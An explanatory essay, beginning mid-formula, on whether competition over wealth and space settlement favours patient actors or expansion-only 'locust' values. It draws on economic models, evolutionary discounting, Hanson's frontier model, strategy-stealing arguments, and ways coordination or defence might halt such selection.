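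e^((0.03 − 0.001)*t*)

| Years | Patient saver's wealth, as a multiple of the other's | Patient saver's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.3 | 81% |
| 100 | 18 | 95% |
| 200 | 330 | 99.7% |
| 500 | 2 million | 99.99995% |

A patient saver who started with only a millionth of the other's wealth would catch up in 476 years. The impatient saver can still grow richer in the meantime. At an interest rate of 5%, its wealth grows at 2% a year, so after a century it is seven times richer. But if the two started with equal wealth, its share of the total has fallen from half to 5%. That share matters in a race because, in Sandberg's calculations, the richer side can win every target if both sides can see what the other is doing.

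### When patience isn't enough

Wealth doesn't always go to the most patient. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves that, under certain conditions, only people's discount factors and beliefs determine who keeps a share of the economy in the long run, and their attitudes to risk make no difference. The main conditions are that total resources stay within fixed limits, and that people can trade claims on every possible event, such as a claim that pays out only if a particular probe arrives.

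Beliefs matter because people who misjudge the odds lose bets to those who don't. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine beliefs and patience into a survival index:

ln β − Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*)

Here β is the yearly discount factor, *p* is the true probability of each outcome and *q* is the probability the trader gives it. Anyone whose index is lower than someone else's eventually loses everything. Suppose the economy depends on one fair coin toss a year, and a trader who discounts at 0.1% thinks heads has a 60% chance. That mistake lowers the trader's index as much as adding two percentage points to their discount rate would. Any trader with correct beliefs and a discount rate below about 2.2% would eventually hold all of this trader's wealth. So a patient actor with slightly wrong ideas about which technologies will work could lose to a less patient one with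 better forecasts.

In a growing economy, survival also depends on η, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as an actor gets richer. Among traders with equally accurate beliefs, Blume and Easley's index for a growing economy favours whoever has the lowest δ + η*g*. This is Ramsey's formula for the discount rate, where δ is pure time preference and η*g* is the effect of growth. If growth is 2%, an actor with a δ of 2% and an η of 1 has a total of 4%, and beats one with a δ of 0.5% and an η of 2, whose total is 4.5%. The winner's pure time preference is four times the loser's. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, also found that survival depends on patience, accurate beliefs and risk aversion together.

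During an AI boom, this effect could be much stronger than the effect of patience. If the interest rate is fixed at *r*, a saver's wealth grows at (*r* − δ)/η. If capital earns 20% a year and two savers both have a δ of 1%, wealth grows at 19% for the saver with an η of 1 and at 9.5% for the saver with an η of 2. After 50 years, the first would be 116 times as rich as the second. The difference in patience in the table produces only a fourfold gap over the same period. A boom would therefore favour actors whose values are closer to linear, and patience would matter more once growth had stopped.

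Patient actors can also lose when people can't trade claims on every possible event. Suppose some investors are far too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Investors with accurate beliefs then expect poor returns, so they may sensibly save less. The optimists save more and end up owning the economy. Blume and Easley describe a related example by Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay, in which a patient trader with correct beliefs loses everything because the only assets are money and one risky investment. Markets in space are likely to have similar gaps, since insurance against events in another galaxy would be hard to sell.

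According to *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007), Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed that a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends will eventually go bankrupt. Once it has enough in reserve, it pays everything else to its owners, and sooner or later a run of losses uses up the reserve. A firm that keeps more than its owners would like has a chance of lasting forever. Over a long enough period, the surviving firms may therefore be ones that hoard resources, even if their shareholders are impatient.

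New arrivals can also reduce the advantage of patient people. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin model an economy with a steady flow of new people who start with nothing. In some cases the most patient people still own all the capital, but in others less patient people keep some, because the patient can't save fast enough to supply the whole growing population with capital.

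### Will automation make saving decisive?

Real economies don't look much like Becker's steady state, partly because most people live on wages. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that this has limited inequality. When the rich build more machines, each machine earns less because there are too few workers to run it, and wages rise. Capital has therefore received only 20% to 40% of national income in developed countries.

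If robots could do all the work, extra machines would stay useful no matter how many there were, and capital's share of income would approach 100%. Nobody could fall back on wages, so wealth would go to those who save the most and invest for the highest long-run returns. Trammell and Patel expect that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would end up controlling all the galaxies.

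The rich might also earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel note that the share of American corporate capital in private companies, which most people can't invest in, has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. A large investor who earned 8% a year and discounted at 3% would get richer faster than a small one who earned 5% and discounted at 0.1%. Access to good investments could therefore matter more than patience.

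Taxes could stop the process. In the earlier example, a yearly wealth tax of 2.9% that fell only on the patient saver would cancel its advantage. Trammell and Patel think a steep global tax on capital would be almost the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The tax would have to be global because owners could otherwise move their capital to wherever the tax was lowest.

Wars and spendthrift heirs have also broken up large fortunes. A fortune with a 1% chance of being lost each year has less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. But patient families as a group can still outgrow impatient ones if there are many of them. Out of 1,000 such fortunes, about seven would survive, and each would have grown enormously compared with a fortune whose owner discounted at 3%. Losses hold patient families back much more if they fall mainly on the rich, as they would if governments or rivals singled out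 the biggest fortunes.

Trammell and Patel suggest that AI could make the world so stable that such losses stop, or let people control how their heirs use their wealth. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Dos Capital* that several assumptions behind their forecast are unlikely to hold, including one he says they leave unstated, that the universe will keep supporting humans. Saving is also a good way to win only while more powerful actors respect the saver's property.

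### Why natural selection produces discounting

Several economists have worked out which discount rate natural selection should produce, and their answers are all above zero. This may help explain why evolution left people so impatient, even if patience is profitable.

*Natural selection and saving* (Collins, 2013) describes one of the earliest attempts to model how natural selection affects saving, a 1990 model by Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart of how much one generation saves for the next. In models of this type, selection favours people whose discount rate reflects the growth rate of the population they compete with. If a population grows at 1% a year, a child born in ten years will make up a smaller share of it than a child born today, so a parent would need about 1.1 children in ten years to match one child now.

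Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, derived a long-run interest rate of ln 2 per generation, or about 2% a year. Rogers reasoned that a child carries only half of a parent's genes, so resources left to the child must double in the meantime to be worth as much in passing on those genes. But Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, found that the formula Rogers used for people's preferences doesn't describe an evolutionary equilibrium, and that the 2% figure doesn't follow.

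*The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2009) provides the clearest result. If people's risks are independent, evolution selects for a discount rate equal to the population's growth rate plus its death rate. With growth of 1% and mortality of 2%, that is 3% a year. If disasters strike whole populations at once, the favoured discount rate is higher than this sum. A disaster that kills parents and children alike slows the population's growth but gives no advantage to those who wait to have children, so the growth rate falls while the favoured discount rate stays the same.

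These results seem to contradict the wealth models, where the lowest discount rate wins. They differ mainly because they discount different things. Ramsey pointed out that anyone who can lend at 5% must treat £1 now as equal to £1.05 next year, however little they discount enjoyment itself. A descendant is more like the £1 than the enjoyment, because getting it earlier gives it more time to produce descendants of its own. A patient saver who is willing to wait forever for the largest final share will still prefer an early start. Similarly, selection can favour having descendants early even when only a gene's final share matters.

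The rest of the difference arises because people die and because sexual reproduction halves each parent's genetic contribution. An AI system that could copy itself exactly and survive through its copies would have neither reason to discount the future. If the number of copies also stopped growing, the discount rate favoured by selection in Robson and Samuelson's model would fall to zero.

Selection may also act differently on groups than on individuals. *A biological theory of social discounting* (Robson and Szentes, 2014) assumes that private saving evolves through competition between individuals, and public saving through competition between groups. In its model, private capital earns at least two to three percentage points more than public capital, which means people accept a lower return when they decide together. This would fit the low discount rates governments use, though the model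 doesn't show that evolution caused them.

### Hanson's model of the frontier

At the frontier, arriving first matters most. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models how this would shape settlers' values over many generations. Probes land at concentrated sources of matter and energy, such as stars, which Hanson calls oases. They build a colony there and send out more probes. Whoever arrives first owns the oasis, because nobody can enforce a claim to an empty one. Colonies either start with varied values or change over time, and each is free to act on its own. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving and that the oases are identical and evenly spread.

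The number of surviving probes that each colony sends to the next set of oases is:

*G* = *R*(*T* − *x*/*v*) / (*C* × *A*(*x*))

Here *x* is the distance to the next oasis, *v* is the speed of the probes and *T* is the time from one landing to the next. A colony therefore has *T* − *x*/*v* years to grow before it launches. *R* is the amount of resources it has left by then, after building a launch site, and *C* is the amount each probe requires. *A*(*x*) is the number of probes it must launch for one to survive the trip.

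The colonists at the leading edge are those who move outward fastest without dying out. They choose the distance, timing and type of probe that maximise their outward speed, *x*/*T*, while keeping *G*, the average number of a colony's probes that succeed, at 1 or more. At the best choice, *G* is exactly 1. If it were higher, colonists could launch a little earlier or aim a little further, and those who did would pull ahead.

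Suppose a colony can launch (*s*/10)² probes after *s* years of growth. The probes fly at half the speed of light, and 37% of them survive each ten light years of travel. The next table shows how fast the frontier moves if each colony aims for the distance at which one probe survives.

| Years of growth before launch | Probes launched | Distance (light years) | Speed of the frontier, as a share of light speed |
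|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.3 | 8 | 26.0% |
| 20 | 4 | 14 | 29.0% |
| 27 | 7.3 | 20 | 29.8% |
| 40 | 16 | 28 | 29.0% |
| 100 | 100 | 46 | 24.0% |

Colonists who wait 27 years advance fastest. If they aimed only ten light years away, nearly three of their probes would survive instead of one, and their numbers would grow quickly. But they would advance at only 21% of light speed, and others would soon be reaching the oases before them.

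Tougher probes are very valuable under these conditions. Hanson calculates that if the chance of destruction is the same in every light year, a trillion ordinary probes are worth a million that can penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that can penetrate four times as far. Colonists should also be nearly indifferent to the risk to any single probe, because losses average out over a huge number of them.

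The rule that each colony leaves one surviving successor applies to a flat frontier. Near home the frontier is a small sphere, so colonists have to multiply to fill it. Its area quadruples between 20 and 40 light years out, so each colony needs about four successors. At 10,000 light years, each colony needs only 1.004 successors for a 20-light-year step. Hanson explains in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that colonists on a curved frontier advance a little more slowly so that more of their probes survive.

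### Infinite patience, but only for what keeps up

Hanson finds that the selected colonists have "infinite patience", but this result applies only to investments whose returns keep up with the wave of settlement. It therefore gives only limited support to the idea that patient actors win the frontier.

Far from its starting point, the wave keeps the same shape as it moves outward. A new colony's value depends on its position relative to the leading edge, not on how far the wave has travelled. In the example, the frontier moves about 30,000 light years in 100,000 years, and a selected colonist values a colony at the leading edge then as much as one there today. The colonist would be willing to invest now in research that its descendants could use to build better probes at that distance, since the knowledge would travel with them.

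A resource that stays in one place is different, because the wave leaves it behind. In Hanson's equations, colonists discount such a resource at the rate their colony is growing when it launches its probes. At that moment they are indifferent between growing for another year and arriving a year sooner, so a year's delay must lose exactly as much as a year's growth would add. In the example, the rate is 7.4% a year, so the resource would lose half its value in about ten years. The rate is lower for colonists further behind the leading edge, but it stays above zero.

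A colony that arrives later can be worth just as much if it is further out. In the example, each extra light year outward raises a colony's value by 28%, so an extra 0.3 light years makes up for a one-year delay. The selected colonists therefore don't have a single discount rate in the ordinary sense, because how much they discount a later good depends on where it will be.

This makes colonists at the frontier look impatient to anyone who stays put. A star can shine for billions of years, but discounted at a steady 7.4% a year, its entire future output is worth less than 14 years of output received today. The colonists would have no interest in slowly collecting its light, and would build probes from whatever they could use quickly. They would also place little value on a treaty that promised them a share of their present star system in a thousand years.

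An actor with an ordinary discount rate of zero would do worse at the frontier, because it would also value the places it passed through. In the example, if it left 1% of its resources at each stop to look after the star for the long term, it would take about 700 years longer to cross 100,000 light years. This delay is only 0.2% of the journey, but the actor would arrive second everywhere along the way.

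Ordinary impatience is a bigger handicap. In the example, each generation takes 67 years and a colony produces only one successor. A colonist who discounted at even 1% a year would value that successor at about half as much as a similar colony today, and so would rather keep the colony's resources than use them all to found the successor. Impatient actors can cross the galaxy in short hops if each hop brings them much more than it uses up, but competition has removed that surplus at the leading edge.

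Patience helps an actor keep investing in expansion that brings no near-term gain. But in this model, selection produces unlimited patience only about the wave, and impatience about everything else, so the claim that patient actors race for the frontier needs qualifying.

### Why selected colonists would stay home at first

The same model suggests that colonists with these values wouldn't rush to leave the solar system. If the home economy grows at a constant rate, waiting twice as long squares the number of probes they can launch, and flying twice as far squares the number needed for one to survive. Waiting twice as long therefore lets them go twice as far, with no loss of average speed. If growth is speeding up, or if they have to build an expensive launch site first, they do better by waiting. It makes sense to leave only once growth has started to slow.

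Hanson proves this for the leading edge when the risk per light year is constant, and for every position in a steadily moving wave. He is more cautious about the first departure from home, which happens before the wave exists. The result applies to that departure only if the first colonists already behave like those whom selection would later favour.

Economic growth has sped up over human history. Hanson notes that the world economy now doubles about every 15 years, compared with every thousand years in the farming era, and speculates that it could one day double every two weeks. If AI caused such a boom, the colonists in his model would delay leaving until it began to fade, just as an ordinary investor would.

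Waiting is safer while the economy at home is growing quickly because, Hanson argues, richer and more advanced forces from home could overrun anyone who left early. As growth and invention slow, anyone who leaves is harder to overrun and has a better chance of staying ahead. The danger of a race may therefore be greatest at the end of an AI boom rather than at its start.

### Who lives behind the frontier?

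Most of the settled universe would lie far behind the leading edge. If everyone there still cared only about catching up, Hanson expects they would use up the best resources and abandon most oases. He compares the result to land after a wildfire, with the kindling gone and the large tree trunks still standing.

But selection against staying behind is weak. A colony that has already fallen far back can leave a few settlers behind with almost no harm to its relatives at the front. Those settlers could develop the oasis and repopulate the neighbouring ones, and Hanson assumes they could defend these oases against later invaders. The long-term use of most star systems would depend on what these settlers happened to want. They could be patient, and a star the frontier colonists thought almost worthless could sustain them for billions of years.

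Slower waves of colonists could also follow the first and use resources that grow too slowly to be worthwhile for the colonists ahead. Colonists in a slower wave would have a lower discount rate for things that stay in place. Hanson points out that if a second wave started from the same place and moved at less than 79% of the speed of the first, it would have reached less than half the volume. Competition could therefore support colonists with several levels of patience at once, with those least patient about local resources in front.

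Hanson hoped that astronomers could test the model, since aliens might have settled our part of the universe in this way. Such settlement would explain why a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found nothing blocking even 1% of their light, but so would an empty universe. Better evidence would be a shortage of the resources that allow the fastest growth, or a visible wall of new settlement far away.

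### Would selection have enough time?

Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that the assumptions in his later chapter would fit at least 5% of our descendants well. One assumption is that faster colonists have enough generations to replace slower ones. Suppose the fastest type starts as one colony in a million and gains 1% on the others in each generation. It would need about 1,400 generations to become as common as the rest. Crossing the galaxy in hops of 20 light years takes 5,000 generations, so selection has plenty of time.

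Selection during the journey would have almost no opportunity to change values if probes could travel very long distances in one trip. Hanson assumes that no probe can reliably and quickly travel a million light years without stopping. Sandberg's calculations suggest otherwise, since the mass of one solar system could be enough to send probes to every star in the reachable universe. Faster probes would still beat slower ones, but values could change over only one or two generations. Distant galaxies would go to whoever had the resources and the desire to launch the best probes from home, so saving and investing before the launch would matter far more than selection along the way.

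The size of the reachable universe sets another limit. Its edge is 16.5 billion light years away, so a wave that stopped every billion light years would run out of new galaxies in fewer than 20 generations. Infinite patience about returns that keep up with the wave makes sense only while the wave is still expanding. Once there is nothing new to claim, colonists who care only about the leading edge have nothing left to invest in, and those who are good at keeping and using what they have gain the advantage.

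A limit on total resources is less of a problem for selection through wealth, and Blume and Easley's main theorem in fact assumes such a limit. Patient owners could keep gaining wealth from impatient ones long after the settlement of space had ended, but only if they were close enough to trade. Once cosmic expansion had separated the groups of galaxies, a patient owner in one group couldn't buy out an impatient owner in another.

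One early winner could prevent selection altogether. Hanson describes a strong central government that gives all colonists nearly the same values and has them stop their neighbours and descendants from changing. Such a government could keep expansion slow if it wanted to. He imagines this control lasting a million years, far longer than any human institution has lasted. AI systems that copied their goals exactly might make such control easier to maintain, as might Forethought's proposal to put an enforcer on every probe. But either would have to be in place before many fast colonists with different values had left.

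## Does competition favour values that care only about expansion?

Two equally patient actors can want very different things. One might want to fill galaxies with happy people, and another with paperclips. A third might have locust values, meaning it cares only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Hanson's frontier colonists come close to this, since they value a place only for how it helps them stay at the leading edge. If settlers like these always win, it hardly matters who launches the first probes or why.

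### Values that speed settlers up or slow them down

The Grabby Values Selection Thesis (2023) holds that some values lead to more expansion than others, so the actors who end up with most of space will tend to have those values. This selection could happen between civilisations or between groups within one. Competition within a civilisation probably matters more, because its members can compete and change over many generations, unless someone fixes their values early.

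It is close to a truism that competition favours values that promote expansion, since people who think of settling other planets as pollution will settle fewer of them than people who love settling. The strength of the effect is harder to establish. If physics sets a top speed that any determined traveller can reach, a civilisation that is mildly keen on expansion will spread about as fast as one that cares about nothing else.

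Concern about suffering may be a bigger handicap, because it gives an actor a reason to slow down and make its expansion safer. Suppose settling a galaxy produces 10 units of good and 2 units of suffering, and a century of preparation would cut the suffering to 0.5. An actor that counts both values a galaxy at 8 without the preparation and 9.5 with it. It should therefore prepare as long as it loses less than about 16% of the territory to rivals in the meantime. An actor that counts only the good values a galaxy at 10 either way, so it gains nothing by waiting.

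If rivals would take more than 16%, the concerned actor does better by launching at once and accepting the suffering. Competition can therefore eliminate precautions even when the people who wanted them remain.

The concerned actor couldn't leave all its precautions against suffering until after it had expanded. It would need a plan for avoiding war before its probes met anyone else's. If the software that runs the expansion can suffer, the harm would start during the journey. The actor might also try joining a less scrupulous fleet to make it more careful, but the fleet would have a reason to drop anyone who slowed it down. These arguments are plausible, but nobody has estimated how much the precautions would slow expansion.

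Selection may also start long before the first launch. One account from 2025 treats history as a series of races between forms of life, planets, species, regions, political systems, companies and finally individuals, in which each winner takes most of what follows. The few winners of the last race would shape the civilisation's expansion, perhaps ten people if control of AI is concentrated and 10,000 if it isn't. The account's guess is that they would be rich, ambitious and technically able, and come from a culture that prizes rapid progress.

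Nothing on that list requires patience about the far future, and a race between companies may reward people who hurry. But the account doesn't measure how strong any of these filters is, and we have only one civilisation to study. A commenter on the 2023 thesis thought the people now competing to control advanced AI were more grabby than average, but not drastically so.

### Copying the fastest strategy

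The main reply is that any patient actor can copy the fastest strategy and pursue its own ends afterwards. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* traces this argument to Carl Shulman in 2012 and Paul Christiano in 2013.

Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start settling an empty universe at about the same time. The Locusts only want to spread, while the Eudaimonians want to create people with rich, happy lives. The Eudaimonians can do nearly as well as the Locusts by acting just like them until they reach the most distant galaxies, and only then turning to their real goal.

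To do this, their probes need only carry some extra instructions. A probe must already hold designs and star maps, perhaps many exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data, so the instructions might add only a billionth to that. Its engines, fuel and machinery weigh far more than its data. Shulman suggested that the instructions might slow the probe by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light years, or about four days, behind.

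Luck would matter far more than a four-day delay. If each side's arrival time varied randomly with a standard deviation of one year, the Eudaimonians would reach 49.7% of the contested galaxies first. The delay would become serious only in an endless universe, where they would be a trillion light years behind after a trillion trillion light years. The race would end long before that, at the edge of the reachable universe.

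The trillionth is an illustrative figure, and it covers only the disadvantage of carrying instructions. Using resources along the way is a much bigger disadvantage. In the earlier example of Hanson's frontier, an actor that left 1% of its resources at each stop fell about 700 years behind over 100,000 light years. So the Eudaimonians can keep up only if, in the places that still matter to the race, they postpone nearly everything they care about.

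The Eudaimonians would also have to waste resources at first. Like the Locusts, they would burn a star if that gained them more territory than they lost. But as unclaimed galaxies ran out, extra speed would gain them less and less territory. Shulman therefore expected them to cut back on burning well before the end, and to have no reason to burn the last places they settled.

Christiano explained why past evolution might be a poor guide to such a race. Animals can't work backwards from a distant goal, so they evolved direct desires for things like food and offspring. Organisations that value growth for its own sake have similarly tended to outgrow those that don't, and an organisation's goals drift as new staff replace old. But an AI system that plans well would expand to serve almost any long-term goal, and could pass that goal on to its copies exactly. Selection would then do little to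 favour one long-term goal over another.

Competition would still favour long-term goals over short-term ones. Christiano concluded that "what natural selection selects for is patience" (quoted in Crawford 2024, *Should we expect the future to be good?*). He expected a mixture of humanity's long-term values to be only modestly worse than his own, perhaps by a factor of ten but probably not by a factor of a thousand.

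### How patient does the copier have to be?

A commenter on Shulman's post agreed that the plan could work, but only for settlers with great foresight and self-control. They would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use a place for their own ends only once it was too far behind the frontier to help with expansion. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

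However, the probe's owner has to want to program it that way. An owner who discounts at 1% a year values a benefit due in 1,000 years at about 1/20,000 of the same benefit now. Such an owner would prefer its probes to start building happy cities soon after landing, and would lose distant territory to settlers who waited to build. Whether values other than expansion can survive a long race therefore depends on how patient the owners who hold them are.

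How long a racer has to wait depends on how far probes can travel without stopping. If probes can reach every star directly from home, as Sandberg's figures suggest, a racer could launch them all early and use its remaining resources as it liked. It would have to care about galaxies its probes would reach in billions of years, but it wouldn't have to put off much at home.

If probes must stop often to build more, each colony at the leading edge has to spend nearly all its resources on its next launch. Settlers could start enjoying a colony only after the frontier had moved past it. They would wait even longer if colonies far behind the frontier could keep helping those in front, for example by sending research or beaming energy. In that case, the most competitive settlers might postpone their own goals for billions of years.

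Actors must also want a lot of resources to have a reason to copy the strategy of those that care only about expansion. A patient actor that wants only one flourishing city might settle enough space to protect it and leave the rest. So even if goals don't otherwise matter, a race for territory favours values that are both patient and close to linear in resources.

### Patient fanatics

Selection for patience would not guarantee a good future, because patient people can have terrible aims. Crawford points out that religious and political fanatics often care a great deal about the distant future too. To show what this could mean, he uses the replicator equation, a standard model of how groups gain and lose shares of a population:

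d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *F*)

Here *x* is a group's share of the population, *f* is its growth rate and *F* is the population's average growth rate. A group's share rises when the group grows faster than average. Suppose 1% of people are patient altruists with a growth rate of 1.5, and everyone else is impatient, with a growth rate of 1. After ten periods, which could be years or decades, the altruists make up 60% of the population.

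In Crawford's next example, 0.2% of the population are patient fanatics with a growth rate of 1.8. The table gives the shares that follow from his equation.

| Periods | Patient altruists | Patient fanatics | Impatient people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 10 | 18% | 71% | 12% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | Almost none |

The altruists' share peaks at about 20% and then collapses. Both patient groups outgrow the impatient majority, but their patience doesn't affect which of the two wins.

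The growth rates are invented. Crawford thinks it implausible that one fanatical group would grow faster than everyone else forever, and equally implausible that altruists would always outgrow every fanatical group. Fanatical movements have spread quickly in times of fear and crisis, and they are more willing to seize power by force, but altruists may have more accurate beliefs and find it easier to cooperate.

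Crawford also doubts that patient people will have the most influence. Altruists who care about the far future have more reason to fear an irreversible mistake, and may doubt that they have the right values to spread, so they could hesitate while others act. Impatient people can also shape the distant future unintentionally, by building institutions for their own benefit that outlast them. In the models of wealth, patient savers win because saving is safe and they know that they want more. In space, however, patient actors who are unsure what to do with a galaxy may be slow to claim it.

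### What a careful actor can't copy

AI safety researchers use the term "strategy-stealing assumption" for the idea that good actors can match any rival by copying its plans. In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed several ways this assumption could fail. The most worrying case was locust values, which care only about expansion.

Suppose racers can gain a little speed by burning most of every galaxy they reach. If both sides want to build something with the galaxies, they would both gain from an agreement to burn less. But the Eudaimonians have nothing to offer a Locust, because its goal is to consume resources. If they copy the Locusts and burn 90% of each galaxy to keep up, their values can survive, but even if they win half of the territory, they will have only 5% of the original resources left to build with.

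Sandberg's figures suggest that burning more resources hardly increases speed. If so, locusts would be much less of a problem. But other things could still stop an actor from copying its rivals. It might refuse to lie, steal or break promises. It might have to protect human beings, who are fragile and take many resources to keep alive. The winning strategy might also involve tyranny or suffering, which the actor considers bad in themselves.

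Some threats are also hard to copy. Wei Dai illustrated this with a game between an altruistic side and a selfish side, only one of which can win. Both value their own victory at 3 and mutual ruin at 0, but the altruistic side values its rival's victory at 2, while the selfish side values its rival's at 0. The altruistic side moves first. On its turn, each side can surrender, wait, or gamble, with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. If both wait, each has a 50% chance of winning.

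On its turn, the selfish side should gamble, because gambling is worth 1.8 to it and waiting is worth 1.5. The altruist can foresee this. Waiting for the rival to gamble is worth 1.2 to the altruist, gambling first is worth 1.8, and surrendering is worth 2, so it surrenders and the selfish side wins everything without taking any risk. Making the altruist more patient would not help. It loses because it cares about what happens if its rival wins.

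Carlsmith conceded that the case against strategy copying is "a little cheat-sy", because he could choose whichever rival made copying look worst. A real search for competitors might never produce Locusts, and a bad actor might have moral rules or vulnerable dependants. He saw this as a reason for hope. He also doubted that competitors can be ranked on a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Values that help a probe cross empty space quickly might be a weakness when it has to live next to others.

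### Could competition produce values we recognise?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in December 2025 that harsh competition need not destroy everything people care about, since it produced human values. Groups that cooperate can defeat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection, loyalty and anger at cheats. Competition also produces variety. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single type has replaced the rest. When one type becomes common, others gain by specialising against it.

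Millidge expects cooperative values to evolve only under certain conditions. The competitors must have roughly equal power and something to gain from each other. They must meet repeatedly, remember who cheated and be able to communicate. Their ability to calculate must also be limited. A human who can't work out the best moment to betray a friend does better with a simple rule against betrayal, whereas a powerful AI might calculate each case separately and not need the rule.

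Settlers racing apart at close to light speed would meet few of these conditions. They might never deal with the same rival twice, and news of a betrayal could take millions of years to spread. Settled regions behind the frontier would fit the conditions better, because neighbours there could trade and punish each other for billions of years. Recognisable values are therefore more likely to evolve among settlers who stay put than among those who keep expanding.

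Patient AI systems could cooperate better than people do, because a longer future makes a good reputation more valuable. But Millidge also notes that long-lived systems with a single goal each, such as paperclips for one and staplers for another, would have less to trade than humans, who want many things at different times.

Commenters on the talk objected that cooperation among AI systems might leave humans out. One wrote that companies also make agreements and build reputations, but a world containing only companies would be dead. The value of a universe full of Locusts depends partly on whether anything in it is conscious. Carlsmith suggested that any mind clever enough to build spaceships and reflect on itself might be conscious, but he considered the question open.

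Distance also makes it harder for actors to spread their own values. A probe sent to another galaxy can exchange few messages with its makers, and its goals might change along the way. Millidge suggested that an AI would not send probes if it expected their goals to diverge too far from its own. An actor that didn't mind what its descendants valued would not have that reason to hold back. Selection could therefore favour actors who care least about preserving their goals, unless goals are easy to preserve.

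### What can the empty sky tell us?

Observations of alien civilisations could show which values win, but astronomers haven't found any. In 2021, Hanson and colleagues proposed that "grabby" civilisations will soon fill the universe, change it visibly and prevent new civilisations from arising in their territory. This would explain why humans appeared so early in the universe's history, since later there would be no room for new civilisations. Their model predicts that our descendants would meet a grabby civilisation in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

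Critics reply that our early arrival can also count against the model. If grabby civilisations will fill the universe, most intelligent beings will belong to one and live much later than we do, so it would be surprising to find ourselves outside them and so early. The result depends on which facts one takes for granted before counting our early arrival as evidence. The model also needs several assumptions to hold at once. If it had five independent assumptions, each 70% likely to be true, there would be only a 17% chance that all of them were.

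Selection might also favour civilisations that are less aggressive than Locusts. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that aggressive civilisations would destroy themselves once they had powerful enough weapons, leaving the peaceful ones to settle the galaxy. Settlers who wanted to keep expanding after meeting others might do better by sharing space than by fighting for it. They would then have reason to avoid drastic changes to their surroundings, since these could attract enemies or spoil the territory for potential partners.

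*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* likewise argues that machines could spread without building anything visible from far away. On this view, the lack of galaxies transformed by huge energy projects suggests that conspicuous civilisations are rare, but it doesn't rule out quiet ones. The paper recommends looking for fainter traces, such as alien artefacts. So far, astronomical observations offer little evidence about whether expansion produces locust values.

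### What could stop the selection?

Competition has reshaped human life before without anyone choosing the result, and Assadi gives farming as an example. Early farmers had poorer nutrition and more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land. Farmers tended to win fights over territory, and over thousands of years hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

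He identifies three things that could prevent one. A world government could ban practices that win contests but that nobody wants. Separate powers could agree on such a ban and enforce it together. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could safely ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without at least one of these, its probability is at least:

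P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier safeguards are missing. Someone who put them at 70%, 60% and 50% would have to accept at least a 21% chance of an evolutionary future, provided that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. If the three probabilities were equal, each would have to be below about 37% to bring the minimum under 5%. Assadi doesn't defend any particular numbers. The minimum would be lower if selection might also fail for another reason, such as a race too short to change anyone's values.

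Accurate copying could make such a failure more likely. Assadi notes that AI systems could use error correction to preserve complicated goals, and could restore an earlier version if their goals drifted. Suppose a probe stores three copies of each instruction and follows the majority. If each copy has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corruption between checks, the chance that two or more are corrupted in the same interval is about three in a trillion. More copies would reduce this chance further. With almost no random changes, few new values would arise for selection to act on.

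But error correction can't remove differences that exist at launch. If one fleet has locust values and another doesn't, perfect copying preserves both sets of values, and the faster fleet still wins. Error correction also can't prevent deliberate changes, or ensure that a probe applies its makers' instructions as they intended in situations they never imagined.

Coordination could deal with those differences before anyone leaves, and it doesn't always require a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, avoided overfishing by drawing lots for numbered spots and moving along one spot each day, and they policed the system themselves. But they could see each other's boats, whereas rivals among distant stars would find it much harder to monitor each other. Rivals might instead build machines together to enforce a treaty, as in the proposal to put an enforcer on every probe.

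Assadi describes a 2015 contest that shows how one side could sabotage such a machine. Programmers competed to write nuclear inspection code that looked honest but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

A world government could enforce its rules more directly, but it would have to last, because one that collapsed after a million years would have controlled only a tiny part of the future. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) is unsure whether competition or a unified government will determine what happens in the long run. He also warns that ending large-scale competition probably wouldn't end suffering. A government strong enough to suppress Locusts could also suppress useful experiments or preserve bad values of its own.

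Strong defence would need the least agreement. Some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life until ocean-going ships arrived, because farmers couldn't reach them. The expansion of the universe will eventually isolate groups of galaxies in the same way. Until then, much depends on whether defending a star system takes fewer resources than attacking it. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defenders would have the advantage at about 80%, and therefore expected unrestrained competition with Locusts to lose only about 20% of the future's value. But the most efficient solar collectors might be large, fragile targets, and some weapons might destroy territory without capturing it.

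Secure borders would let the Eudaimonians stop racing once they had claimed their share, without having to trust neighbouring Locusts. They would still have to claim that share first, which is why Assadi adds that defence may remove the need for coordination only if people are willing to give up consumption now for benefits in the far future.
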